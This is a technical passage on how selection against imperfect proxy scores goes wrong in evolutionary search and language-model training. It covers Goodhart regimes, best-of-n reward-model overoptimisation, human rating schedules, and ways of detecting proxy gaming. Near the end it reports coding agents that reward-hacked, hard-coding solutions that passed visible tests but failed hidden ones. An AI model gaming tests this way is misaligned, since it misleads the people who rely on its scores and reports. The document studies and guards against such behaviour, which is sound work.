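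The critical value depends on how large the noise is compared with the effects of mutation. Let m be the ratio of their standard deviations. For one type of noise, the Laplace distribution, and a very large population, the formula that Talyigás and colleagues derived simplifies when m is a whole number:

critical γ = (m − 1)/(m + 1).

If the noise is twice as large as the mutation effects, the best γ is 1/3, or 46 parents in a population of 100,000. If it is three times as large, 316 parents is best, and if it is nine times as large, 10,000. When the noise is smaller than the mutation effects, there is no critical value and a handful of parents is best. These numbers are only a rough guide for real searches, because results approach the formula very slowly as the population grows. By the formula, keeping the top 20 of 100 would be too strict only if the noise were nearly five times as large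 as the mutation effects.

Strong selection also reduces diversity, which Talyigás and colleagues measure by counting how many generations back two random individuals share an ancestor. In the luckiest regime, this number is roughly m, regardless of population size. With m = 3, a person who returned after ten generations would be choosing among very close relatives. In the fittest regime, the number grows with the logarithm of population size. Less noise reduces diversity in the luckiest regime but increases it in the fittest, so diversity is lowest near the boundary between them. These approximations come from a related model that is easier to solve, and the researchers' simulations broadly agree with them.

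In this model, the noise in the score averages zero and offspring don't inherit it, so a new generation's average score equals its average quality. Quality still rises when selection is too strong, but more slowly. The slowdown therefore comes from luck rather than proxy gaming.

The main result also held in simulations with normal noise and in a version with sexual reproduction. No one has tested it on living organisms, though the paper suggests an experiment in which microbes would have to swim through a tube and only the best-placed would reproduce. The model also assumes that a mutation is as likely to improve a candidate as to harm it, however good the candidate already is. This isn't true of real designs, so the best parents are harder to replace.

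### Errors with heavy tails

Talyigás and colleagues assume that the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. Scoring errors can violate this assumption. If an evaluator has a bug like the one that let a program redefine the length of a list, most candidates' scores have no error, but a rare candidate's score has an enormous one. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. The standard example is a power law, in which doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number.

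*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes three regimes, which depend on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the goal's. In the benign regime, the goal has the heavier tail and further optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, further optimisation becomes useless (the weak regime) and then harmful (the strong regime). The theorems behind these regimes come mainly from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). They cover a single selection from a fixed distribution, usually with an error independent of H, and describe what happens to H as the share of candidates kept shrinks towards zero.

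Two examples of the kind they analyse show the difference. In both, H is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, the error is exponentially distributed with an average of 0.1. In the second, the error follows a power law. It is never below 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds x is (0.1/x)³.

| Candidates kept | Average H, exponential error | Average H, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
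| Top 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 1.2 million | 0.90 | 0.52 |

With the exponential error, a candidate with an H of 1 needs 0.1 less luck than one with an H of 0.9, so it is 2.7 times as likely to pass any high threshold. In this weak regime, a stricter threshold doesn't change the mix of candidates that pass, so average H stays at 0.90.

Under the power law, by contrast, the best possible candidate's advantage shrinks as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1.1, the best candidate needs an error of 0.1 and the worst needs 1.1, so the best is 1,331 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 11, they need errors of 10 and 11, so the best is only 1.33 times as likely to pass, and the winners are almost a random sample of the population. This is the strong regime, although the harm here is the loss of the gains from milder selection.

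Ordinary statistics would not reveal the danger, because the power-law error has the smaller standard deviation (0.087, compared with 0.10) and its score has a correlation (ρ) of 0.96 with H before selection. As a rough guide for such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1). The minimum share is then about 48 per cent at a correlation of 0.9, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is cautious. In the power-law example it gives a minimum of 30 per cent, but average H continues to rise until the program keeps only about 8 per cent.

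If H also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether H or the error has the heavier tail. If H does, scores become more reliable as they get more extreme. Strong enough selection does harm if the error's tail is heavier, though in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples the harm begins only when selecting about the top one in four million.

Whether the error is independent of H matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) constructed a case in which worse candidates tend to have larger errors. As the threshold m rises, average H falls towards its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, in proportion to 1/m² for one power law and 1/m⁴ for a lighter one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a more extreme case, in which average H falls without limit. The error in that case averages zero and has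 the same variance at every level of H, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates.

Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, because the tail of the error is unknown. The same is true of evolutionary search, since nobody knows H for most candidates. Maier and colleagues also call the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, but not knowing the tail doesn't make a heavy tail likely, and the theorems cover only a few families of distributions. The possible size of the error depends on the type of score. A faulty measure of length could be wrong by millions, whereas a score for the share of requirements met can't be wrong by more than 1, although an exploit can still get full marks on a bounded score.

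### Choosing the best of n answers

Experiments on language models have tested selection on a learned score using best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a question, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This is equivalent to one generation of selection with a single survivor.

Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of the chosen answer depends on n. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers. For best-of-n it is

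KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

or 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of KL, the average gold score of the chosen answers followed the curve

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy and R starts at 0. The researchers found this formula by trial on data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where KL is four times as large. The decline is slow as n increases because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If the best n were 100, the chosen answers would remain better than average until n reached about 5 million, assuming the formula held that far. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm.

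Normal noise alone can't explain the decline, because the formula for the winner's curse predicts that H always rises with P. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to strong selection finding answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, the same weakness as in the learned model of empty space.

Later studies mostly extend these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 to judge the results. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b ln d), also fitted these methods well. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall of R is better established than the exact formula.

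Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. Their theory limits the improvement to roughly

σ√(2 × min(KL, ln M)),

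where M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of the gold score. This explains why the gold score at first rises with the square root of KL. It also implies that extra samples stop helping once n is roughly as large as the number of relevant comparisons. More data helps slowly, since √(ln M) grows by only 40 per cent when M grows from 600 to 300,000.

The measured peaks closely followed √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted almost equally well, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The main results concern the height of the peak, so they neither confirm nor revise the decline in Gao and colleagues' curve. Both studies used a gold model instead of people, and two reward models may share errors that a person would notice.

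The shortage of data matters especially in interactive evolution. A person who picks the best of nine candidates 20 times supplies 160 comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that their proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Models with a few well-chosen inputs can work with fewer comparisons, as Hornby and Bongard's did, but a search that uses a model trained on few comparisons can still select only weakly before stronger selection stops helping.

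Nor is a power law necessary for harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. Suppose right answers score higher on average (μ₁ > μ₂) but wrong answers have a wider spread (σ₂ > σ₁). A larger n then helps at first, but the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring right one, at about

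n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this happens at about n = 3,000. If the second standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about n = 7. The formula gives the scale of the best n, not its exact value, but it shows that a small difference in spread, which an operator is unlikely to know, can greatly change the safe amount of selection.

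### From one selection to many generations

These single-selection results apply only partly to an evolving population. If the noise is independent of H and drawn afresh in each generation, a candidate with a higher H is always at least as likely to become a parent as one with a lower H. Even in the strong regime, selection can't make the parents worse on average than the population they came from. In the power-law example, the parents' advantage shrinks from 0.42 to 0.02, which would nearly stop the search. Average H would fall only if mutation lowered it by more than selection raised it. The model of Talyigás and colleagues doesn't cover power-law noise, so this is a deduction about each generation, not a result about long-term evolution.

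When error is inherited, quality and error are no longer independent after the first selection. A low-quality candidate needs a large error to pass the threshold and a high-quality one does not, so quality and error become negatively correlated among the parents. The next generation inherits some of this correlation. A theorem that assumes independence may therefore hold for the first generation but fail for the second.

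Repeated selection can also raise P much further than a single choice can. In the example of the flattering texts, stronger selection starts to lower H when P reaches about 10, which is 8.9 standard deviations above the first generation's average. A single choice from the first generation's distribution would have to be the best of about 5 × 10¹⁸ texts to reach that value. Evolution with a population of 100 reaches it in six to seven generations, as long as mutation maintains the variation, because each generation starts from the parents selected in the previous one.

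Best-of-n sampling has a built-in limit that evolution lacks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the most severe failures for a class of scores that includes some tails heavier than exponential, though not power laws. It avoids them because the highest score in n draws grows only as a power of ln n. Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution, because each step changes the model that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, while in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. A proxy score that works well for picking the best of 1,000 candidates may therefore fail after a few generations of much milder selection.

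## How often people need to be asked, and about which candidates

Asking for ratings more often gives errors in the proxy score less time to build up, but it exhausts the rater's patience in fewer generations. If a person will make only 20 choices, the operator has to decide how many generations to run between them and which candidates to show each time. Researchers in interactive evolution have studied both decisions with simulated users. Engineers face a similar problem when the true standard is a slow computer simulation, and they have developed rules for when to run it and when to rely on a faster, approximate model.

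### Twenty choices at five intervals

In their experiment with strings of 100 bits, Quiroz and colleagues got better results when they asked the simulated user less often. They tried five intervals between picks and several ways of choosing the nine strings on display, with 30 runs of each combination. Every run ended after 20 picks. The table gives the average number of ones in the best string at the end of a run, for displays of the nine strings with the highest proxy scores, nine random strings, or nine strings chosen to differ from one another.

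| Rating interval t | Generations in a run (approximate) | Top nine | Random nine | Diverse nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70.0 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| 2 | 40 | 73.4 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| 5 | 100 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 79.0 |

The numbers of generations are inferred, because the paper equates 20 picks with 20 generations, which is true only at t = 1. In its example for t = 20, each pick guides the next 20 generations, so a run of 20 generations would contain one pick at the start and one at the end. Two picks could hardly produce a string with 79 ones, since the best of 100 random strings has only 62 or 63 and the proxy score rewards similarity to the pick rather than the number of ones. The runs with longer intervals between picks must therefore have lasted more generations.

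The comparison holds human effort equal but not computation. With 20 picks, the program bred 2,000 strings at t = 1 and about 40,000 at t = 20. The extra breeding takes almost no time for bit strings or page layouts, but it would take a long time if each candidate were a robot controller that needed an hour of simulation. The results do not show which interval is best for a fixed number of generations.

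Most of the gain came from lengthening the interval between the user's picks to five generations (t = 5). At t = 1, the user picks again after a single generation, before the population has moved far towards the previous pick. A few more generations let its features spread, so the next display starts from a higher level. Quiroz and colleagues concluded that t = 5 worked as well as the longer intervals and gave the user more chances to intervene.

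### Why long intervals looked safe

These results make long intervals between human picks look safer than they would be under most other proxy scores. Once the population consists of near-copies of the last pick, the similarity score keeps it there, so another ten generations change little.

The improvement comes from the user's picks, and the automatic score only preserves it between picks. Suppose every candidate is a copy of a pick with 58 ones, with a 1 per cent chance that each bit has flipped. About one copy in five then has more ones than the pick, and a random display of nine copies contains at least one of these nearly nine times in ten. The user picks an improved copy, the population becomes copies of it, and the process repeats. Progress slows as the strings get better, because at 75 ones only about one copy in nine is an improvement.

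A score that extrapolates behaves differently. In the example of the flattering texts, average human judgement peaks near generation 6. By generation 20 it would be about −14, and a person returning then would have to choose among texts far worse than the originals.

Quiroz and colleagues had earlier evolved screen layouts, scoring them half on written design rules and half on similarity to the user's pick. Average fitness kept rising when they asked the user only occasionally, and they attribute much of the rise to the rules. But the rules are part of the proxy score, so fitness would have risen whether or not users liked the layouts. This was one reason for the later experiment with bit strings, which removed the rules and measured quality separately.

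Long intervals between displays can work with a learned model too. Hornby and Bongard's comparator succeeded with 25 generations between them, though it was retrained on each new set of choices and the simulated user never made a mistake.

### Which candidates to put on the screen

The top nine was the best display at short intervals and the worst at long ones. At t = 1 the population is still varied, and showing the highest scorers spares the user many poor strings. After 20 generations under one pick, the highest scorers are almost identical to that pick, so the user sees nine versions of something already chosen. In the calculation above, about 37 of 100 copies would have no flipped bits, more than enough to fill all nine places. The real populations cannot have converged that completely, because runs with the top nine still reached 74.6 ones at t = 20, but the same tendency probably limited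 their progress.

To find nine diverse strings, the program uses principal component analysis to reduce each string to two numbers, sorts the population into nine clusters, and shows one string from each. At t = 20, this method and choosing nine strings at random both did clearly better than showing the top nine, and their results were almost identical. At t = 5, the differences between the top, random and diverse displays were small enough to be chance. A random display may therefore be good enough for an operator who asks only every ten or twenty generations.

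The researchers also varied the number of strings shown. Showing six gave worse results than showing nine, while showing 12 or 18 gave better results, and the advantage of 18 was large at t = 5. Among random strings, the best of nine has about 57.4 ones and the best of 18 about 59.1, so doubling the number shown raises the winner's lead over the average from 7.4 to 9.1. But the user also has to look at twice as many candidates, and Quiroz and colleagues warn that people may give up sooner. Every run had 20 picks, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20 picks from 18 strings are better than 40 picks from nine, which would take about as much looking.

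Another way to enlarge the display is to add candidates from other people's populations. In a version with several simulated users working at once, each saw nine strings from their own population and nine from the others'. This worked about as well as showing 18 strings from one population. However, the simulated users all wanted the same thing, unlike people choosing dresses.

### When the answers are unreliable

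Quiroz and colleagues also tested the five intervals with random errors in the simulated user's counts. The next table gives the results for errors with standard deviations of two ones (σ = 2) and five ones (σ = 5).

| Rating interval t | Top nine, σ = 2 | Diverse nine, σ = 2 | Top nine, σ = 5 | Diverse nine, σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 59.9 | 64.4 |
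| 5 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 65.2 |
| 10 | 64.6 | 72.7 | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

With moderate errors, longer intervals still helped if the display was diverse. With large errors, longer intervals no longer helped, and the extra generations at t = 20 produced no improvement.

The winner's curse accounts for much of this. Suppose the number of ones in the nine strings on display has a standard deviation of 2. A user who makes no mistakes picks a string with about 3.0 more ones than the average of the nine. If the user's errors have a standard deviation of 5, the expected advantage falls to 1.1. The interval determines how long each mistake guides breeding, so at t = 20 one bad pick is the target for 20 generations.

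A diverse display helps the user recover from a mistaken pick. The researchers point out that if the user picks the third-best string by mistake and the next screen shows only its closest relatives, there is nothing better to switch to. A varied display still includes some strings that differ from the mistaken pick. Even with small errors (σ = 1), the average at t = 5 fell from 76.3 to 70.9 for the top nine, but only from 77.1 to 76.2 for the diverse nine.

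An operator who wants to lengthen the interval should therefore know how consistent the rater is. One easy way to check is to show the rater a few displays twice and see whether the choices agree.

### False optima

Engineers who evolve turbine blades use a simulation of the air flow around each blade as their true standard. The simulation always gives the same blade the same score, but it can take hours to run, so the search needs a learned model to score most of the candidates. In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) proposed rules for dividing the work between the model and the simulation, which they called evolution control. Such rules were needed because they found that evolution converges on a wrong solution if the model has a false optimum, one that the true function lacks.

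A related patent, Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, describes experiments in which this happened. The inventors trained a neural network to imitate the Ackley function, a test function of two variables, using 600 points that an earlier evolutionary run had visited. The true function has its lowest point at (0, 0), but the network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and evolution guided by the network's scores went to the false minimum. The same thing happened with another standard function, Rosenbrock's, after training on 150 points. In both cases the training points lay mostly along the path of the earlier search, so the network had little information about the rest of the space. Ratings from an interactive session are distributed in much the same way, because people only rate what the population has produced.

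Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima for functions of two variables, but this remedy failed with 12 variables. The inventors added 450 random points to 1,000 existing ones, and the networks fitted the training data well, yet evolution still converged on wrong solutions. In two dimensions, 150 points are enough for a grid with about 12 values per variable, but in 12 dimensions a grid with only two values per variable needs 4,096 points, far more than the 450 added. A page layout or a melody can easily have more than 12 variables, so a person could not cover its search space with ratings in advance and would have to rate candidates during the search, in the regions it enters.

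### How many true evaluations were enough

Evolution control takes two basic forms. Individual-based control evaluates some of the candidates in each generation with the true function and the rest with the model. Generation-based control evaluates some whole generations with the true function and the others with the model. In both cases, the results from the true function are also used to train the model.

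Honda Research Institute Europe's patent reports how many candidates individual-based control had to check on the 12-variable functions. Each generation had 12 offspring, three of which became parents, and the inventors averaged their results over ten runs. When the program checked candidates at random, the search on the Ackley function converged correctly only if it checked at least nine of the 12. Checking the candidates the model ranked highest worked much better, and retraining the model on the results improved the search further. Two checks per generation were then enough for the program to report its best candidate's true fitness, but finding a near-optimal solution took about six. On the Rosenbrock function, the search needed six checks without retraining and five with it.

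Two checks were enough to close the proxy gap at the top of the population, which made the program's estimate of its best candidate accurate, but steering the population well enough to find a good candidate took six.

When a learned model scores the candidates, the high-ranked ones are the best to check because the model's overestimates collect among them. They may also be unlike anything in the training data, so a true evaluation of one can correct the model where it is most wrong. In the experiment with bit strings, showing the top nine candidates worked worst at long intervals. That experiment used a similarity score, which ranks highest the candidates most like something the user has already seen, so a choice among them adds little.

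About half of all candidates is far more than a person could rate. These experiments used generations of only 12, so the required share may be smaller in large populations. But even if six ratings per generation were enough for a population of any size, ten generations would require 60 ratings, rather than the nine of a single display. Correct convergence on a standard test function is a stricter requirement than people often have, since they will accept a fairly good design. Still, the results give no assurance that a score learned from a handful of ratings will lead the search to the right place.

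The patent also describes an earlier method by other researchers that evaluated candidates with the true function about as rarely as people might be asked to judge them. Once every 50 generations, it evaluated only the highest-scoring candidate, replaced the worst example in the training set with the result, and retrained the network. This could work on simple problems, but the network misled the search when the true function was complex.

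### Adjusting the frequency to the model's error

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the model's current accuracy. Jin calls this impractical because accuracy can vary greatly during a run, and cites an experiment in which a fixed frequency made the search oscillate strongly. Jin and colleagues instead proposed using the true function more often when the model has recently been wrong. Measuring the model's accuracy over the whole search space would be very difficult, so their method measures it only where the population currently is. This is reasonable because most mutations are small, so the next few generations will probably stay nearby.

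The patent describes the method for whole generations. In outline it runs like this:

1. Divide the run into cycles of L generations, and choose a number c of generations in each cycle to evaluate with the true function.
2. During the cycle, evaluate every candidate in those c generations with the true function and score the other generations with the model.
3. At the end of the cycle, compare the true values with the scores that the model gives the same candidates. The typical difference is the current error, E.
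4. Retrain the model, with more weight on new data from the region where the search is likely to go next.
5. Set c for the next cycle according to E, and start again.

The number of checked generations is never less than a minimum, usually one, so that fresh information about the model's error is always available. It never exceeds a maximum, which is at most L. One formula that fits the description is

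c = c_min + (E/E_max) × (c_max − c_min), with the second term rounded down,

where E_max is the largest error that the operator will tolerate. Suppose a cycle has six generations, c can range from 1 to 6, and E_max is 2 points. An error of 0.5 then gives c = 2, and an error of 1.3 gives c = 4. From 2 points upwards, the program evaluates every generation with the true function.

When the model has a false global optimum, the patent advises that c should generally exceed half of L. The adaptive rule is meant to save evaluations when the model is good, but the patent's description of the method gives no figures for the saving. The patent also advises against long cycles, because the error measured in the last cycle is a poor guide to the model's error in a region the population reaches much later.

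To apply the rule to human ratings, the program would have to check selected candidates, since nobody will rate all 100 members of a generation, and adjust either how many it checks or the interval between ratings. It would also need ratings on the same scale as the proxy score, because picking the best of nine candidates shows only whether the person's choice matches the model's top candidate. Nine ratings on that scale would let the program estimate the typical size of the model's error, but an estimate from so few values is commonly off by about a quarter. A rule that reacted strongly to each estimate would often change the interval unnecessarily.

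For exploits, a more serious weakness is that the rule reduces checking after a period in which the model was accurate, so a new exploit that arises just after such a period gets the least checking. A sensible precaution is to cap the interval between checks well below the takeover time, however accurate the model has recently been. If takeover takes nine generations, for example, the cap might be five.

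### Four schemes on the same budget

In Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, four ways of choosing candidates for true evaluation compete on three test functions of ten variables. Each scheme could use the true function 1,200 times, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. The neural network was small and learned only from the 50 most recent evaluations, so that it would fit the region around the current population. The schemes worked as follows:

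- The best strategy bred 12 offspring and checked the six that the network ranked highest.
- Pre-selection bred 24 offspring, used the network to discard half of them, and checked all 12 that remained.
- The clustering technique sorted 12 offspring into six groups of similar candidates and checked the one nearest the centre of each.
- A combined method formed the same kind of groups but checked the candidate in each group that the network ranked highest.

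Pre-selection was the most dependable of the four schemes. On the Ackley function, it beat an ordinary search without a model in almost all 20 runs, while the results of the other three schemes varied widely. On the simplest function, a smooth bowl, every scheme except the "best strategy" did significantly better than the ordinary search, and the schemes did not differ significantly from each other. On the Rosenbrock function, no scheme did significantly better than the ordinary search, perhaps because the network was too small to represent the function. Letting a genetic algorithm adjust the network's structure improved most of the results.

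Pre-selection and the best strategy differ mainly in which candidates may become parents. Under pre-selection, all parents come from the candidates that the true function has evaluated. A mistake by the network can waste a true evaluation or discard a good candidate, but it cannot by itself put a bad candidate among the parents. The other schemes allow a candidate to become a parent on the network's estimate alone. The drawback of pre-selection is that it runs for fewer generations. With 12 true evaluations per generation, a budget of 1,200 lasts for 100 generations, whereas with six it lasts for 200.

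When a person's judgment is the true standard, pre-selection would have a model screen many offspring and show the person the nine most promising, and only candidates from that display would reproduce. Twenty rounds of rating would then give 20 generations, rather than the 200 possible with ten unsupervised generations per round. But the model could screen 1,000 offspring for each display, and its errors could not accumulate across generations because a human choice would follow each of its selections. This seems suitable when offspring are easy to produce and the proxy score is doubtful. If useful designs need hundreds of small successive changes, however, 20 generations may be too few.

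Another option is to check the candidates whose predicted fitness is least certain. The patent *Reduction of fitness evaluations using clustering techniques and neural network ensembles* describes a method by Emmerich and colleagues that considers both a candidate's predicted fitness and the estimated error of that prediction, and is more likely to re-evaluate candidates with a large estimated error. The model learns more from checks on such candidates than from another familiar example. These checks can also uncover good candidates that the model underrates, which a display of the top nine would leave out.

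The method relies on the model's estimate of its own error, which can be wrong. For example, the straight line that overrated empty pages fitted all its ratings closely, so a program that judged uncertainty by the quality of the fit would not have asked about an empty page. The empty page's distance from anything the person had rated would have been a better warning. A display can reduce the risk of these failures by mixing candidates from the top of the ranking, candidates far from all earlier ratings and random candidates, though none of these experiments tested that exact mixture. A display that steers the search well may still be a poor sample of the population, so how many candidates a person must see to find an exploit is a separate problem.

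### Asking about every candidate

Powers, Pell and Bongard, in *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization*, took the opposite approach and had people, not a model, judge every candidate. They wanted to let people guide any existing search method without redesigning it. A program between the method and the raters converts their judgments of whether one candidate is better than another into the numerical scores that search methods require.

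The program stores candidates in a binary tree. The first candidate gets a score of 0. Each new candidate is compared with the first and moves right if it wins or left if it loses. If that place is occupied, it is compared with the candidate there, and this repeats until it reaches an empty place. A candidate that ends up at the far right gets one point more than the previous best, and one at the far left gets one point less than the previous worst. Any other candidate gets the average of the scores of the two candidates directly above it on its path. For example, if the second candidate beats the first, it gets 1. If a third then beats the first but loses to the second, it gets 0.5.

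Powers and colleagues tested the method on 24 standard functions with 13 search methods. Each search method proposed 5,000 candidates in each of 120 runs, and simulated participants answered the questions. When all the answers were correct, in almost every case the search did at least as well as one with direct access to the function. One method, which estimates slopes from small random steps, did significantly worse on 12 of the 24 functions.

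When 95 per cent of answers were right, 34 per cent of the combinations of method and function did significantly worse than with direct access, and only two did significantly better. Lower accuracy reduced performance further. A likely reason is that one wrong answer causes a lasting error in the tree. A candidate in a balanced tree of 5,000 goes through about 12 comparisons, and at 95 per cent accuracy the chance that all 12 are right is only 54 per cent. A mistake near the end of the path moves the candidate slightly, but an early mistake can put one of the best candidates in the lower half, and the program never repeats the question. As Powers and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation was probably too harsh in one respect, because real people make fewer mistakes when the difference between candidates is large.

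The method also requires far more comparisons than one person would have the patience to make. Even in a perfectly balanced tree, placing 5,000 candidates takes about 54,000 comparisons, or 150 hours of work at ten seconds each. The framework could suit a large group of paid raters or a search with a few dozen candidates, but it does not reduce the number of candidates that people have to judge.

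*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) is a search of the second kind. It evolved reward functions, which are short programs that score the behaviour of a simulated car or robot while it learns. GPT-4, a language model, wrote the first reward functions and produced new ones by changing or combining earlier ones. The system trained an agent with each reward function until the agent stopped improving, then recorded its behaviour. People watched pairs of clips, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and chose the one they preferred. They also ticked boxes to say what was good or needed improvement, and the system added this feedback to GPT-4's later prompts.

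The system converted the choices into fitness using the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. A win raises a candidate's rating and lowers its opponent's, and a win over a highly rated opponent counts for more. Unlike a position in the tree, an Elo rating can recover from a mistaken answer if the candidate is compared again. A new reward function stayed in its group only if its fitness was at least the group's average.

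Hazra and colleagues contrast REvolve with Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model also writes reward functions but an automatic fitness function chooses among them. They object that anyone who could write a good fitness function for driving could probably have written a good reward function directly. They report that agents trained with REvolve's reward functions outperformed those from other leading methods. However, the comparison with Eureka does not isolate the value of human judgement, because the two systems also search differently. Eureka keeps only the best candidate in each round, while REvolve maintains a varied population.

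In REvolve, people judge only an agent's finished behaviour, while an automatic score, the reward function, guides the many thousands of actions it tries during training. Asking people at this point is useful because an agent trained to convergence has had ample opportunity to exploit a faulty reward function. The fault is therefore likely to show in the agent's behaviour, causing that reward function to lose comparisons and leave fewer descendants. A clip of 30 or 40 seconds can still miss a fault that appears only occasionally.

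## How proxy gaming can be detected

The proxy score can rise whether candidates are improving or exploiting errors in the score, so detecting gaming requires other information. Human ratings are the best source, but they cover only the audit sample, the few candidates that the program shows to people to check the proxy score. An operator can also add measurements that are not used in selection and, between ratings, run automated inspectors that look for exploits.

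### What nine ratings can reveal

Suppose a share p of the population carries an exploit and a person rates n candidates chosen at random. Each of them is free of the exploit with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the sample includes at least one carrier is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share with the exploit | Chance that nine candidates include it | Candidates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 299 |
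| 5% | 37% | 59 |
| 10% | 61% | 29 |
| 30% | 96% | 9 |

Nine ratings without an exploit are therefore weak reassurance. If a quarter of the population carried an exploit, a sample of nine would still miss it about one time in 13. The formula assumes that the population is much larger than the sample, but detection isn't much easier in a smaller population. If only one candidate in a population of 100 carries the exploit, a person has to rate 95 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

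The formula also holds only if people recognise every exploit they see. If they notice only half, the chance that nine ratings will catch an exploit present in 10 per cent of candidates falls from 61 to 37 per cent. People can easily miss a fault that shows up only occasionally, as when a robot behaves well for the length of a video clip.

The exploit that took over a population of 100 under tournaments of two had a 31 per cent chance of appearing in a random sample of nine candidates after two generations, 77 per cent after four and 95 per cent after five. A random sample will probably miss it while it is rare and easy to remove.

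### Top scorers and random candidates

Displaying the top scorers reveals a spreading exploit sooner than displaying random candidates, because the exploit spreads by raising scores. If it lifts its first carrier above every other candidate, that carrier is displayed immediately. Weaker exploits are also more likely to be displayed. For example, if 10 per cent of the population carries an exploit that adds half a standard deviation to the proxy score P, carriers make up about 20 per cent of the top nine in 100. A display of those nine includes at least one carrier nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for nine random candidates.

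Showing the operator only the top scorers can reveal a strong exploit but miss others. Candidates using the strong exploit can fill all nine places and hide a weaker exploit ranked just below. An exploit will never appear if the candidates that use it have other flaws that keep them in the middle of the ranking. The operator also can't estimate the population's average quality from its highest scorers. Showing a mix of top scorers and random candidates lets the operator both find exploits and measure the damage, provided the operator keeps the two groups' ratings separate.

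### The gap, the ranking and held-out scores

The most direct measure of proxy gaming is the mean proxy gap of a random sample, plotted by generation. In the flattering-text example, the gap has grown by about 4 points by generation 5. The average of nine ratings at that point has a standard error of about 0.7, so the growth is easy to see. Mean human judgement H is still rising in generation 5, so proxy gaming can be detected from the gap before the texts start to get worse.

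Measuring the gap requires ratings on the same scale as P. If people only rank the candidates or compare them in pairs, the operator can instead measure the share of pairs that P and the person put in the same order. Nine candidates form 36 pairs. A score unrelated to the person's taste would order 18 of them correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 23 correct pairs would be weak evidence that P tracks the person's taste. The operator therefore needs to combine several rounds or look only for large changes. If the person only picks a favourite, the program can record where P ranked it. A useful score should rank the favourite near the top, while an unrelated score would rank it fifth on average.

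Rank agreement can stay high even after an exploit has spread through the population. If every page layout has its text squeezed into one corner, P may still rank the pages correctly by their remaining differences, even though the gap is enormous. An error that is the same for every candidate also widens the gap without changing the ranking. Rank agreement can also fall without any gaming, as the breeding simulations showed, so both measures are worth plotting.

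A held-out metric is a measurement that selection does not use, such as the jailbreak tests in the search for Gemini probes. It takes no human time and can cover every generation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested how well such measurements expose exploits in code. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each with some tests visible to the agent and up to ten others hidden. Across three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On inspection, seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts with a flaw such as a slow algorithm.

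Three other shortcuts also passed the hidden tests, which came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same omissions. A held-out metric is more informative if it measures quality differently from the proxy score, rather than adding more examples of what that score already measures. Some of the hard-coded solutions failed even the visible tests, so researchers who want to count every exploit need to examine failed programs too. These failures matter less in an evolutionary search, because low-scoring candidates rarely become parents.

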